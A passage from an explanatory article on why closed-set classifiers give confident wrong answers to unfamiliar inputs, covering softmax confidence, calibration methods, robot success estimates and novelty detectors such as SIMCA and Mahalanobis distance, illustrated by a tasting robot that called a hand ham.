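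All these figures concern new objects made of listed materials. The stainless steel and tin in the 2018 test were new to the network, but both are metals, and "metal" was an available answer. Neither experiment tested materials missing from the list. A closed-set classifier's accuracy on those must be 0%, because it can only give names on the list. The 2018 network could only have called a china mug metal, plastic, wood, paper or fabric. If one in five objects in a home were made of an unlisted material, an accuracy of 81.6% on the others would come to about 65% overall, and the reported figure would not reflect the drop. An experiment could still show which wrong names unlisted materials receive and whether those mistakes are dangerous, since a robot that classifies a hand as wood may grip it as it would grip wood.

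### Lists that the user can write

Developers can let the list grow. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes a cycle in which a program marks an input as unknown, a person names it, and the program adds the name to its list of classes. If the tasting robot did "remember" foods that were missing from its database, as one early account claimed, it had something similar. The cycle starts only when the program marks an input as unknown, so a program that labels a hand as ham would not prompt a person to name it.

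Some newer systems, called open-vocabulary models, need no training examples for a new name. An early and influential one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two neural networks turns a picture into a row of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a row of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on captioned pictures so that the numbers for a picture and its own caption end up close together. To classify a new picture, the user types a list of names, and the program picks the name whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

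The last step uses the same nearest-match rule as the tasting robot, but its dictionary contains words instead of spectra. If the user types "ham, bacon, Camembert, baguette" and supplies a photograph of a hand, the program returns one of those foods. If the user adds "hand", it will very likely return "hand", though nobody trained it on a class of that name. This is an advance, because extending the list takes a second's typing and no laboratory work. But someone must still think of the word beforehand, and the program will give any object missing from the list one of the listed names.

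Adding "something else" as a fifth name is less useful than it looks, because the program compares the picture with the numbers for that phrase. Those numbers depend on the captions that contained it, and few people caption a photograph of a hand "something else".

A vision-language model that writes its answers takes a picture and a question and produces text word by word, so it can answer "a hand", "this isn't food" or "I can't tell". It doesn't have to choose from a fixed list, but the question can still present one. Asked which of four cheeses a photograph shows, the model may pick one even if the photograph shows none of them, because most four-option questions in its training data had a right answer among the options. It can also invent a name that isn't on any list, since its output can be any text.

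Measuring how often a particular model declines a list that doesn't fit therefore requires a test that includes questions whose right answer is "none of these". A high score on photographs of listed objects can't show how often it declines, for the same reason that the household robot's 81.6% couldn't.

None of this carries over directly to the robot's infrared sensor, because CLIP works on photographs, and a photograph of the reporter's hand would show its fingers. A model with an unlimited vocabulary that received only the infrared spectrum would have the same difficulty as the robot, because the spectra of human flesh and pork overlap. It could output "hand", but the spectrum might give it no basis for choosing that word over "ham".

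### Three ways to read the answer

When the robot spoke the name of a ham, ham was probably the closest entry in its dictionary. A matching program computes the closest entry, and the chemistry of skin and pork makes that result plausible. But which entry is closest depends on which measurements the program compares and how much weight it gives each one. In the four-food example, the cup is closest to bacon when water and fat are compared together, but closest to the baguette on water alone.

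Most listeners would have taken the robot's answer to mean "this is ham", which is false. The closest entry in the dictionary can correctly identify an object only if the object is one of the foods listed there. The visitors' hands were not, but the robot said the same thing it would have said about a slice of ham.

The reading shows at most that a hand and ham absorb light similarly, so it doesn't support the headlines' claim that people taste like ham. The nearest match on a list may not even be a close one. The four-food program's nearest match for a plastic cup was bacon, which doesn't show that the cup tastes like bacon.

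## What a confidence score means and why it fails on unfamiliar inputs

In most classifiers, the confidence score depends on how much better the chosen name fits than the other names do. An object that fits all of them badly can still get a high score. This could mislead a listener, who would naturally take a high score as a sign of a good match and a low score as a warning that the object may not be on the list.

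### Softmax and the four foods

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the raw scores into shares of 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the raw score of class k, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the shares sum to 1. The classifier names the class with the largest share. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of taking that share as the confidence score.

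The program that compares a reading with four stored foods can produce such scores too. It can give each food a raw score equal to its distance from the reading divided by 0.05, with a minus sign in front so that nearer foods score higher.

| Stored food | Hand: raw score | Hand: share | Cup: raw score | Cup: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | −1.4 | 89% | −17.2 | 0.02% |
| Bacon | −7.8 | 0.1% | −8.5 | 97% |
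| Camembert | −3.6 | 10% | −12.5 | 1.8% |
| Baguette | −6.3 | 0.7% | −13.0 | 1.1% |

The program labels the hand "ham" with 89% confidence and the plastic cup "bacon" with 97%, although the cup's reading is six times as far from bacon as the hand's is from ham. The cup's score is even higher than the 93% that a real slice of ham would get with a reading of (0.66, 0.14).

This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Ham is 0.11 closer to the hand than Camembert, the runner-up, which makes ham's share about nine times Camembert's. Bacon is 0.20 closer to the cup than Camembert, so its share is about 54 times as large. If every food were 1.00 farther from the cup, all four raw scores would fall by 20. The top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor, and bacon would still get 97%.

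At best, then, 97% is the probability that the object is bacon if it is one of the four foods. The probability that it really is bacon also depends on how often an object with this reading is one of the four, which softmax can't provide. If one in ten objects with this reading were one of the four foods, the probability of bacon would be 9.7%.

### Far from the training data

Neural networks compute their raw scores differently, and in a common type the problem can get worse as inputs get further from the training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, which multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results, and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in such networks almost any input, multiplied by a large enough number,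 will get a confidence score arbitrarily close to 1.

Their argument starts with each unit passing on either its sum or zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network only multiplies and adds, so each class's raw score is a linear formula in the inputs. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern applies in a region with flat sides. A straight line that leaves such a region can't re-enter it, so a line heading outwards crosses a limited number of borders and then stays in one region.

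In that last region, every raw score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class overtakes all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to the distance travelled. Suppose a network has only two classes, ham and bacon, whose scores start equal and rise by 3 and 2 respectively for each unit of distance. After one unit, ham leads by 1, which softmax turns into 73% confidence. The confidence rises to 99.3% after five units and 99.995% after ten, even though the input has not become any more like ham.

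The proof requires that the input can grow without limit, but real sensor readings have limits. The share of light that a sample reflects lies between 0 and 1, and so does the brightness of a pixel in a typical image file. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but they found that networks can still give high confidence to meaningless images within the permitted range. They multiplied the values in images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then cut the values back to the range that images can have. In networks trained in the ordinary way on four sets of images, at least 98.7% of these cut-back images still got more than 95% confidence.

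One of these networks had learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, mostly animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of those classes, 0.764 on photographs from a collection with other classes and 0.825 on noise. Of the two unfamiliar kinds of input, noise was the stranger but got the higher score, as happened with the hand and the cup.

Hein and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to give all ten classes equal shares on noise images, including noise they had altered to raise its score. Its average confidence on ordinary noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and it made no more errors on its own classes than before. On photographs of house numbers, which also fell outside its classes, the average dropped from 0.800 to 0.263. But it stayed at 0.764 on the photographs from the other collection and hardly changed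 on two further sets of photographs. They note that the scores were harder to reduce for images that resembled the training photographs in structure.

A different formula for the raw scores removes the problem at long distances. In a radial basis function network, each stored example adds to a class's score only when the input is close to it. Far from every example, all the raw scores are near zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the shares are then nearly equal. Suppose the four-food program set each food's raw score to 10·exp(−100d²), where d is the distance to the food. The cup's confidence would drop to 25%, an even split among the four foods, but the hand's would rise to 99% because the hand is close to ham.

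In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) deliberately searched for images that would get high confidence scores. They started with random images, changed them at random and kept the versions that a network scored highest for each class. With a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images for every digit that scored at least 99.99% but that no person would have recognised as digits. A network trained on 1,000 classes of photographs was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, images resembling television static had a median confidence of only 21.59%, although they passed 99% for 45 classes. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

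The patterned images often contained some feature that set their class apart, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. That feature was enough for a high score because the network had learned to distinguish a baseball from 999 other things, which didn't require detecting the rest of the ball. The images came from a search for high scores, so they don't show how often an object that someone happens to put in front of a sensor will get one. The researchers also retrained the digit network with an extra class for such images, but the same search found new images that fooled it.

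### Checking the scores against the answers

A confidence score could still be useful if it were calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level.

To measure how far a classifier falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

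ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m.

Suppose a tasting robot names 100 foods, all of them on its list, each at 90% confidence, and gets 90 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Visitors then present 20 unlisted objects, and the robot names each of these at 90% confidence too, necessarily getting all 20 wrong. Accuracy over the 120 objects is 90/120, or 75%, while the average confidence is still 90%, so the ECE is 0.15. With 100 unlisted objects, accuracy would be 45% and the ECE 0.45. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so its calibration depends on what people give it to classify.

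Lowering every score to 75% would bring the ECE on the 120 objects back to 0. But the scores would then be too low for the foods, 90% of which are named correctly, and still far too high for the unlisted objects. The right correction also depends on how many unlisted objects there will be, which the developers can rarely know in advance.

This example also shows that a robot can have an ECE of 0 while giving every input the same score, which doesn't help its user decide which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well. In its simplest form, this is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The robot's Brier score on the 100 listed foods is 0.09. A robot that gave 100% to its 90 right answers and 0% to its ten wrong ones would score 0, although both robots have an ECE of 0. Adding the 20 unlisted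 objects raises the first robot's Brier score to 0.21.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that many accurate neural networks of their time were overconfident: their scores were higher than their accuracy. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a newer 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, although it named more photographs correctly. The researchers suggest an explanation but don't claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for giving a high share to the right class. Once a large network gets almost all its training examples right, it can improve further on them only by raising its confidence. Its confidence then also rises on new examples, where it makes more mistakes.

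Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax:

confidence = largest value of exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between raw scores and so lowers the confidence. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the classifier gives the same names as before. Developers choose T by finding the value at which the network's shares best predict the right names for labelled examples held back from training. This takes a fraction of a second. The adjustment cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of another network, on a collection with 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%.

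Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the held-back examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If a developer chooses T using ham, bacon, Camembert and baguettes, the result depends only on how often the program confuses those foods with one another. If the best T for the four-food program were 2, the hand's score would fall from 89% to 68% and the cup's from 97% to 80%. Both scores are lower, but the cup still outscores the hand, and neither score reflects the actual chance that the answer is right, which is zero.

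Far from the training data, a fixed temperature helps even less. In the two-class network where ham's lead grows by 1 per unit of distance, a temperature of 2 halves the lead, so an input must be twice as far away to get the same confidence.

### Noisy readings and missing knowledge

A classifier may be unable to tell what an object is for two different reasons. Suppose a sample reads (0.625, 0.20) in the four-food example, exactly halfway between ham and Camembert. Softmax gives each 49%. If real ham and real Camembert both sometimes produce this reading, storing more examples of either won't settle which one this is. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise or an ambiguous measurement, and only a better measurement can reduce it, such as one that adds a wavelength at which the two foods differ.

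The plastic cup is difficult because nobody has stored anything like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more examples. Softmax can express the first kind of uncertainty by splitting its shares, but it has no separate way to express the second. The cup's 97% means only that its reading is far from any border between two foods.

An ensemble is one way to detect missing knowledge. Developers train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and average their shares. The networks all learn to fit the training examples, so they tend to agree on inputs similar to those examples. On unfamiliar inputs, the examples don't determine the answer, so the networks may disagree.

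Suppose three networks out of five call a cup "bacon" at 97%, the other two call it "baguette" at 97%, and each gives the remaining foods 1% apiece. The average for bacon is 59%, well below the 97% each network gave its own answer. Five networks that each gave bacon 59% would produce the same average, but in that case every network would have scored the reading as ambiguous. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the networks' separate answers as well as the average.

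Bayesian methods apply the same idea to every possible set of weights. They give each set a probability, according to how well it explains the training data, and average the predictions:

p(k|x) = ∫ p(k|x, θ) · p(θ|data) dθ

Here x is the input, k is a class and θ is one complete set of weights. A large network has too many possible sets of weights to compute this exactly, so researchers use approximations. In Monte Carlo dropout, the program runs the network many times on the same input, with a new random selection of units switched off each time, and averages the results. Variational inference replaces each single weight with a simple range of plausible values and draws weights from those ranges.

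None of these methods can reliably flag the reporter's hand as unfamiliar. If its reading resembles the training data for ham, every network in an ensemble will probably answer "ham". Networks can also make the same mistake on inputs unlike any in their training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that two separately trained networks both gave some unrecognisable images scores of at least 99.99%, though other images fooled only the network they were generated to fool.

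### How ensembles held up under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared these methods on data that differed from the training data. They trained networks on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. They then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The objects still belonged to listed classes, so the distortions were a form of distribution shift. Each ensemble had ten networks, and the researchers chose the temperature using undistorted photographs.

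The table shows the ECE for the middle of the range of distortions and for the point that a quarter of the results exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
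| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction here, but its advantage shrank as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. The benefit didn't come simply from having more weights, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. Calibration still got worse for every method as the shift increased, and an ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation of one.

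The ranking didn't hold in every test. When the researchers replaced some of the entries in advertising data with random ones, temperature scaling gave a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the plain network's 0.097. The ensemble's ECE of 0.100 was also no better than the plain network's, though its Brier score was. Full variational inference did well on handwritten digits, but the researchers could not get it to work well on larger problems.

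Objects that belonged to none of the trained classes were harder still. When Ovadia and colleagues gave digit-reading networks images that didn't show digits, most of the methods produced high confidence scores. They also trained classifiers to identify ten classes of bacteria from fragments of DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the ten classes they had learned. On the mixture, even with the best method, again the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given at 90% confidence or more were right.

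### Newer vision models

The networks in these comparisons are old. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and adjust it to their own classes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that classifiers made this way are substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. The improvement came from the earlier training, not the models' larger size.

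The belief that networks become less well calibrated as they become more accurate has also weakened. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer types of network. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Zollo and Zemel summarise the later evidence as showing that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated.

Correcting the scores afterwards still gives mixed results. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), the usual corrections work well on newer models when the photographs are familiar or only mildly distorted, but under severe shift they can leave the scores worse calibrated than before. *Where are we with calibration* found that some corrections do help under shift, including a version of temperature scaling that also uses examples from outside the listed classes. Those extra examples probably explain the difference,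 since a correction can only account for conditions that appear in some form in the data used to fit it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clean satellite images and then tested foundation models on images with heavy artificial cloud. For models trained on satellite data, the ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. With an average gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, a user would do better to ignore the scores. Ensembles only partly reduced the error. Using a Gaussian process for the final classification step roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with about the same accuracy. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples.

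### Robots that estimate their own success

A robot that acts on its answers needs an estimate of whether the action will work. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Some of these models treat each command as a set of choices from fixed lists. OpenVLA, which is openly available, chooses seven values at each step, six to move the arm and one for the gripper. For each value, softmax assigns a share to every option and the robot uses the option with the largest share, so at this level the model is a closed-set classifier of movements.

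Zollo and Zemel tested whether those shares predict success. They averaged the shares of the chosen options before the robot's first movement and compared that average with whether the robot completed the task. They studied four models on four sets of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and added compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the sets. They ran 500 trials for each of the 22 combinations. The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381.

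| Model and task set | Successful trials | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 |

In the last row, OpenVLA completed barely half of its tasks, and its confidence probably averaged about 0.9. NORA's error must have come mostly from scores that were too low, because it succeeded in 96% of trials and scores that were too high could account for at most 0.04 of the error. UniVLA shows the same pattern, so a robot can be good at its tasks and still estimate its chances of success badly.

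The mismatch is understandable, because the model was never trained to make the shares predict a task's outcome. They describe the relative weight the model gives each possible next movement. The researchers followed OpenVLA through its trials and found that calibration improved until about halfway, presumably because the camera had supplied more information by then. Towards the end it stopped improving or got worse again. After a robot drops an object, the model may still give a high share to an obvious next movement, even though the task can no longer succeed.

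One of the tasks was to put a wine bottle on a rack. In a trial that Zollo and Zemel picked as an illustration, the confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot knocked the bottle over. In another trial, the confidence fell to a similarly low level while the robot was gripping the bottle, but the robot still succeeded.

The researchers tried two corrections. The first rewrote each instruction in 20 ways, for example replacing "pick up" with "lift" or "grasp", and averaged the confidence over all the versions. The robot still acted on the original instruction. This lowered OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial tasks from 0.088 to 0.053 but made almost no difference for MolmoAct. The second correction addressed calibration differences of up to a factor of two among the seven values in a command. It used Platt scaling, a standard method that passes the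 confidence through an S-shaped curve fitted to past successes and failures. Fitting a separate curve for each value, instead of one curve for all seven, reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

All these trials took place in simulation, on the kinds of tasks the models had trained on. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating the results as evidence that such robots are safe in the real world. An ECE of 0.046 on familiar objects doesn't indicate what the ECE would be if someone's hand lay where the soup tin should be. The 20 rewordings might not help, because they all go to the same model with the same picture.

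Research in 2026 has concentrated on how confidence should change during a task. A common method averages a model's uncertainty over the whole run. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a failed run may look normal except for a brief rise in uncertainty just before the failure, which the average hides. They instead use the highest value in a short moving window. For example, if the uncertainty is 0.1 at 95 steps and 0.9 at five consecutive steps, the average over the run is 0.14, while a five-step window reaches 0.9.

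In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) train the estimate directly on outcomes. Their method, borrowed from reinforcement learning, adjusts each estimate towards the one a moment later, and the last estimate towards the actual success or failure. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated and real robots. They also found that the shares of single movements, which others had judged a poor guide, became competitive once calibrated this way.

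Training the robot's own model to give better confidence scores can make the robot worse at its tasks. In *CalVLA* (2026), outcome-based training made the scores better at separating failures from successes than several of the alternatives tested, but the robot completed fewer tasks on average. It was also unclear whether the training was any better than leaving the model unchanged and fitting a simple linear formula to its internal values.

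*VLAConf* (2026) separates two quantities that softmax combines. One part of the system scores how closely the model's internal state resembles those in successful demonstrations, and another uses recorded outcomes to turn that score into a probability of success. The first part checks whether an input resembles anything in the training data, which softmax never does for the plastic cup.

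## How a machine can test whether an input is unfamiliar

A confidence score compares the labels a classifier knows with one another, so it can't show whether any of them fits the object. To test that, a program can compare the input with the training data and discard the classifier's answer if they differ too much. Researchers call this test a novelty detector. Food chemists, who work with the same kind of infrared spectra as the tasting robot, had similar methods decades before the robot mislabeled a hand.

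### A model of one class

A food inspector usually needs to know whether an oil is what its label claims, rather than which of four oils it is. Chemists call this authentication. Rodionova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2016), in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication*, argue that many of their colleagues use the wrong method for it. Discriminant methods learn the differences between the listed classes, so they can't properly classify a sample that belongs to none of them. A fraudster can use an oil that isn't on the list, and Ordoudi, Strani and Cocchi (2023), in *Toward the Non-Targeted Detection of Adulterated Virgin Olive Oil with Edible Oils*, warn that routine tests often miss unexpected adulterants.

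The alternative is a class model, which describes one class alone and can reject a sample that fits no class. A widely used method for building one is SIMCA (soft independent modelling of class analogy). To model ham, the program takes the spectra of many slices and finds the direction in which they vary most (the first principal component). It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, and keeps only the first few components. Each slice then has a position along these few components instead of hundreds of readings.

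For a new sample, the program calculates two distances. The first, Hotelling's T², measures how far the sample lies from the average ham within the model:

T² = Σₐ tₐ²/sₐ²

Here tₐ is the sample's position along component a, and sₐ² is the variance of the ham slices along it. The second distance, Q, measures how much of the sample the model can't describe. The program rebuilds the spectrum from the components alone and adds up the squared errors:

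Q = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the actual reading at wavelength j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt one. The program rejects the sample if either distance exceeds a limit, which the developers usually set so that about 95% of genuine samples pass.

The four-food example shows why both distances are useful. Suppose slices of ham differ mainly in how much fat replaces water, so one component is enough to model them. The slices have a standard deviation of 0.04 along that component and 0.01 across it. The 95% limits are then about 3.8 for T² and 0.0004 for Q.

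| Sample | Water, fat | Distance from stored ham | T² | Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.07 | 3.1 | 0 | Ham |
| Cooked chicken | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.005 | Not ham |
| Plastic cup | 0.00, 0.60 | 0.86 | 450 | 0.02 | Not ham |

The hand and the chicken are the same straight-line distance from the stored ham. The model rejects the chicken because it has less water than ham but lacks the extra fat that would normally replace that water. The hand differs from the average ham in the same way a fattier slice would, so the model accepts it as ham.

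A full SIMCA system has a separate model for each class, and a sample can pass one, several or none. Its users therefore need to know how often a model accepts samples of its own class and how often it rejects samples of the others. *A Review of the Discriminant Analysis Methods for Food Quality* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls these the recognition rate and the rejection rate. In one study it covers, SIMCA models of three milk powder brands had a recognition rate of 84.3% and a rejection rate of 91.6%.

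### Four coffees and eight outsiders

Coffee from certain Brazilian regions carries a protected name and a higher price, so sellers have a reason to fake it. Tessaro, Mutz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring portable NIR spectroscopy in transmittance and reflectance modes*, bought 20 coffees from each of four such regions and built a class model for each region, using a version of SIMCA that sets its limits from the data. They also bought eight speciality coffees without a protected name from the same part of Brazil and kept them for the final test.

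The team measured every coffee with portable near-infrared instruments, once by reflecting light off the dry grounds and once by passing light through a filtered brew. For the dry grounds, the four models made 97.1% to 100% of test decisions correctly. The least accurate model, for the Mogiana region, wrongly accepted one coffee from another region and one of the eight outsiders. Results were poorer for the brews, probably because water dominated their spectra and hid the differences in the coffee.

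With brewed samples, the Mogiana model accepted five of the eight outsiders. Its accuracy was still 92.8%, because outsiders were only eight of the 69 test samples. A novelty detector can therefore have high overall accuracy and still accept most of the samples it is meant to reject.

The figures for genuine coffee are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had only 20 real coffees per region, so they generated 20 synthetic spectra for each region by blending real ones with their nearest neighbours. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a synthetic test sample could be a blend of two coffees the model had trained on, which would make it easy to recognise. Each model's test included ten samples representing genuine coffee, but half were synthetic, leaving five real packets per region.

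The unfamiliar samples were all coffee too. That makes the study a demanding test of whether the models can catch a mislabelled packet, but it can't show whether they would reject roasted barley or a hand. They would probably reject a hand, since it is mostly water and ground coffee contains little water.

A class model can also reject genuine samples. Reale, Marsili and colleagues (2026), in *Volatilome Characterization of the Flat White Onion of Fara Filiorum Petri*, built a SIMCA model of a traditional Italian onion from its aroma compounds. In the test, the model rejected all the other onions but recognised only 88.9% of the genuine ones. The risk grows when the reference samples are few or too alike. Ordoudi and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of olive oil fraud and found that almost a third described their sampling poorly, while many of the others used fewer than 15 pure oils. They found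 few studies that allowed for differences in olive variety, origin or harvest year. A model built from one year's oils may reject genuine oils from the next.

### Novelty scores for neural networks

Developers can add a novelty detector to a finished neural network without retraining it. The detector reduces each input to one number, the novelty score, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score crosses a set limit. There are dozens of ways to compute the score, and most build on a few basic ideas.

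The simplest test uses the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that this probability tends to be higher for inputs that a network classifies correctly than for inputs that it misclassifies or that are out-of-distribution. They offered the test as a baseline for others to improve on.

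The energy score uses the raw scores zₖ directly:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A low energy means that at least one class has a high raw score. If all the raw scores fall by 20, the energy rises by 20 while the softmax probabilities stay the same, so the energy contains information about overall fit that softmax discards. In some networks, including ReLU networks, raw scores can grow with distance from the training data. The energy then falls, and a remote input wrongly looks more familiar.

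Other detectors use the network's features, the row of numbers that it computes just before the raw scores. Mahalanobis distance compares the features f of a new input with the average features μ of each class:

d² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the training features vary and how they vary together. After dividing by it, a small departure in a direction where the training examples hardly vary can count for more than a large one in a direction where they vary a lot. SIMCA rejected the chicken on the same principle.

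A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from the new input to the closest one. It can instead use the distance to the tenth or fiftieth closest, which reduces the influence of a single odd training example.

All four scores can be calculated for the four-food program, using its water and fat readings as features. The Mahalanobis distances in the table are based on the assumption that every food's readings vary in the same way as ham's.

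| Input | Largest softmax share | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of ham (0.66, 0.14) | 93% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Hand | 89% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Plastic cup | 97% | 8.5 | 20 | 0.43 |

Every score except the softmax share puts the cup far from the hand and the slice of ham. A limit of 0.10 on the distance to the nearest food rejects the cup but accepts the hand. Lowering the limit to 0.065 would reject the hand and accept this slice of ham, but it would also reject a slightly fattier slice with a reading of (0.64, 0.16).

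### How well the scores work

Because the limit is adjustable, researchers often use a measure that doesn't depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest food, and three slices of ham score 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09, while a hand scores 0.07 and a cup 0.43. The cup scores higher than all three slices and the hand higher than two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%.

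However, a user has to pick a limit. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower rate is better.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC for the four basic scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on ImageNet. "Near" outsiders are harder to tell from the listed classes than "far" ones.

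| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

No method was best on every test. The nearest-neighbour score was the best of these four on CIFAR-10 but third on ImageNet's near outsiders, where Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing. Part of the gap between near and far outsiders on ImageNet exists because the researchers sorted them into those groups by how hard they were to detect.

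Mahalanobis distance has since become effective again, largely because networks now supply better features. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it on DINOv3, a family of networks trained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. The average AUROC over nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets was 98.4% with the smallest network tested and 99.4% with the largest. On the hardest pair, it rose from 86.4% to 97.0%.

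The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. In tests reported in *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026), the ASH-S method had an average FPR@95 of 32% with one ImageNet classifier and 99% with another, which means it accepted almost every unfamiliar input with the second. Energy beat the softmax share on two of the three networks and did worse on the third. Developers therefore have to test a detector on the network they plan to use rather than rely on a published ranking.

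### Near misses

In many test collections, the unfamiliar photographs come from a different source than the familiar ones, so a detector can succeed by picking up on a difference in photographic style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing its unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers and could not match 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. One was labeled "electric ray" but showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that isn't among the classes.

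Trained annotators examined each of these photographs using image searches and a description written by an AI model. They confirmed that 655 showed an identifiable object outside the list, and found that 962 contained a listed object. In 980 cases, they couldn't decide even with these aids.

Most detectors did poorly on the 655 confirmed outsiders. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best combination tested had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, even with the largest DINOv3 network and an improved Mahalanobis distance. No combination of any kind got below 51%. Over half of the photographs showed a close relative of the class on the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The reporter's hand probably resembled ham just as closely to an infrared sensor.

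Developers sometimes try to improve a detector by tuning it on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of unfamiliar input. The usual check tunes the detector on half of a dataset of unfamiliar inputs and tests it on the other half. Lee and Kang instead left the whole test dataset out of the tuning. The table shows the average AUROC for a heavily tuned detector (a linear formula fitted to all the network's features) and for a score that needs no tuning.

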